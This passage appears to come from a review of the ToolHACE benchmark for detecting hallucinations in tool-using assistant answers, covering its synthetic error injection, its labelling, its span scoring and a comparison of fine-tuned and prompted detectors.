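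Many of the edits change the source and leave the answer unchanged. In one example, the assistant correctly reports a colour as R=184, G=147, B=115. The script then changes the tool's values to 95, 72 and 54, so the answer contradicts them. A detector can't find this error from the wording of the answer, because the wording is the same as before the edit. This removes one of the shortcuts that may exist in the code benchmark.

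Other edits did leave traces. At first, 99% of the answers that offered an impossible action ended with a "Would you like" question. Ivanov and colleagues reworded these endings and added similar ones to clean answers. They also found that answer length gave away two of the error types, so they added clean examples to correct this. There may be other patterns they didn't notice.

The labels for the edited examples came directly from the edits. DeepSeek-v4-Flash and GLM-4.7 marked the errors in the natural answers, and GPT-4o reviewed every case that both had called faulty, plus a sample of their disagreements. Three language models then checked the test set, and an example stayed in if at least two accepted its label. Ten people checked 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type.

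The span score is strict about boundaries. A predicted span counts only if its IoU with a gold span passes 0.75. In the bridge answer, marking "$4 million" when the gold span is "cost $4 million" would fail, with an IoU of 0.67. But the score covers only faulty answers for which the detector named the right error type. False alarms on clean answers, the main weakness of the chat models on code, don't lower it. The response-level scores, which do include clean answers, are therefore essential here. All scores are out of 100:

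| Detector | How it was adapted | Span F1 | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | fine-tuning on ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | fine-tuning on ToolHACE | 76.1 | 93.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | fine-tuning on ToolHACE | 65.5 | 94.6 |
| ModernBERT-large | fine-tuning on ToolHACE | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| Kimi 2.6 | prompt | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | prompt | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | prompt | 65.5 | 64.5 |
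| Qwen3.5-2B | fine-tuning on RAGTruth | 44.3 | 72.0 |
| ModernBERT-large | fine-tuning on RAGTruth | 44.2 | 60.3 |

The prompted models located spans about as well as the trained encoders. Their prompt included a definition of each error type and an instruction to return the shortest possible span, which may be why they did much better here than on code. Adding five worked examples changed their span scores by no more than two points, although the paper's text describes a sharp drop.

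The four detectors in the table that were trained on ToolHACE led the prompted models by more than 27 points at response level. Some of this lead could come from remaining traces of the edits. Separate scores for the natural answers would help to show how much, but Ivanov and colleagues don't report them.

Detectors trained on RAGTruth seem to keep using its span boundaries on other data. On answers that contradicted the tool output, the RAGTruth-trained Qwen3.5-2B had a response-level F1 of 70.5 but a span F1 of only 22.1. ToolHACE's annotations often cover a single value in these cases, so a detector that marks a longer phrase gets no credit.

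Another experiment suggests that training on errors injected by the same process as those in the test set isn't enough to produce a high score. Ivanov and colleagues applied their synthetic edits to Glaive, a different collection of tool dialogues, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on the edited data. On ToolHACE, this model had a span F1 of 47.3 and a response-level F1 of 56.0, below all three prompted models on both measures. The Glaive data differed in other ways, with 86% of its examples faulty, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the injection process. But if the detectors trained on ToolHACE had outperformed the prompted models mainly by recognising traces of the synthetic edits, the Glaive-trained model should have done much better.
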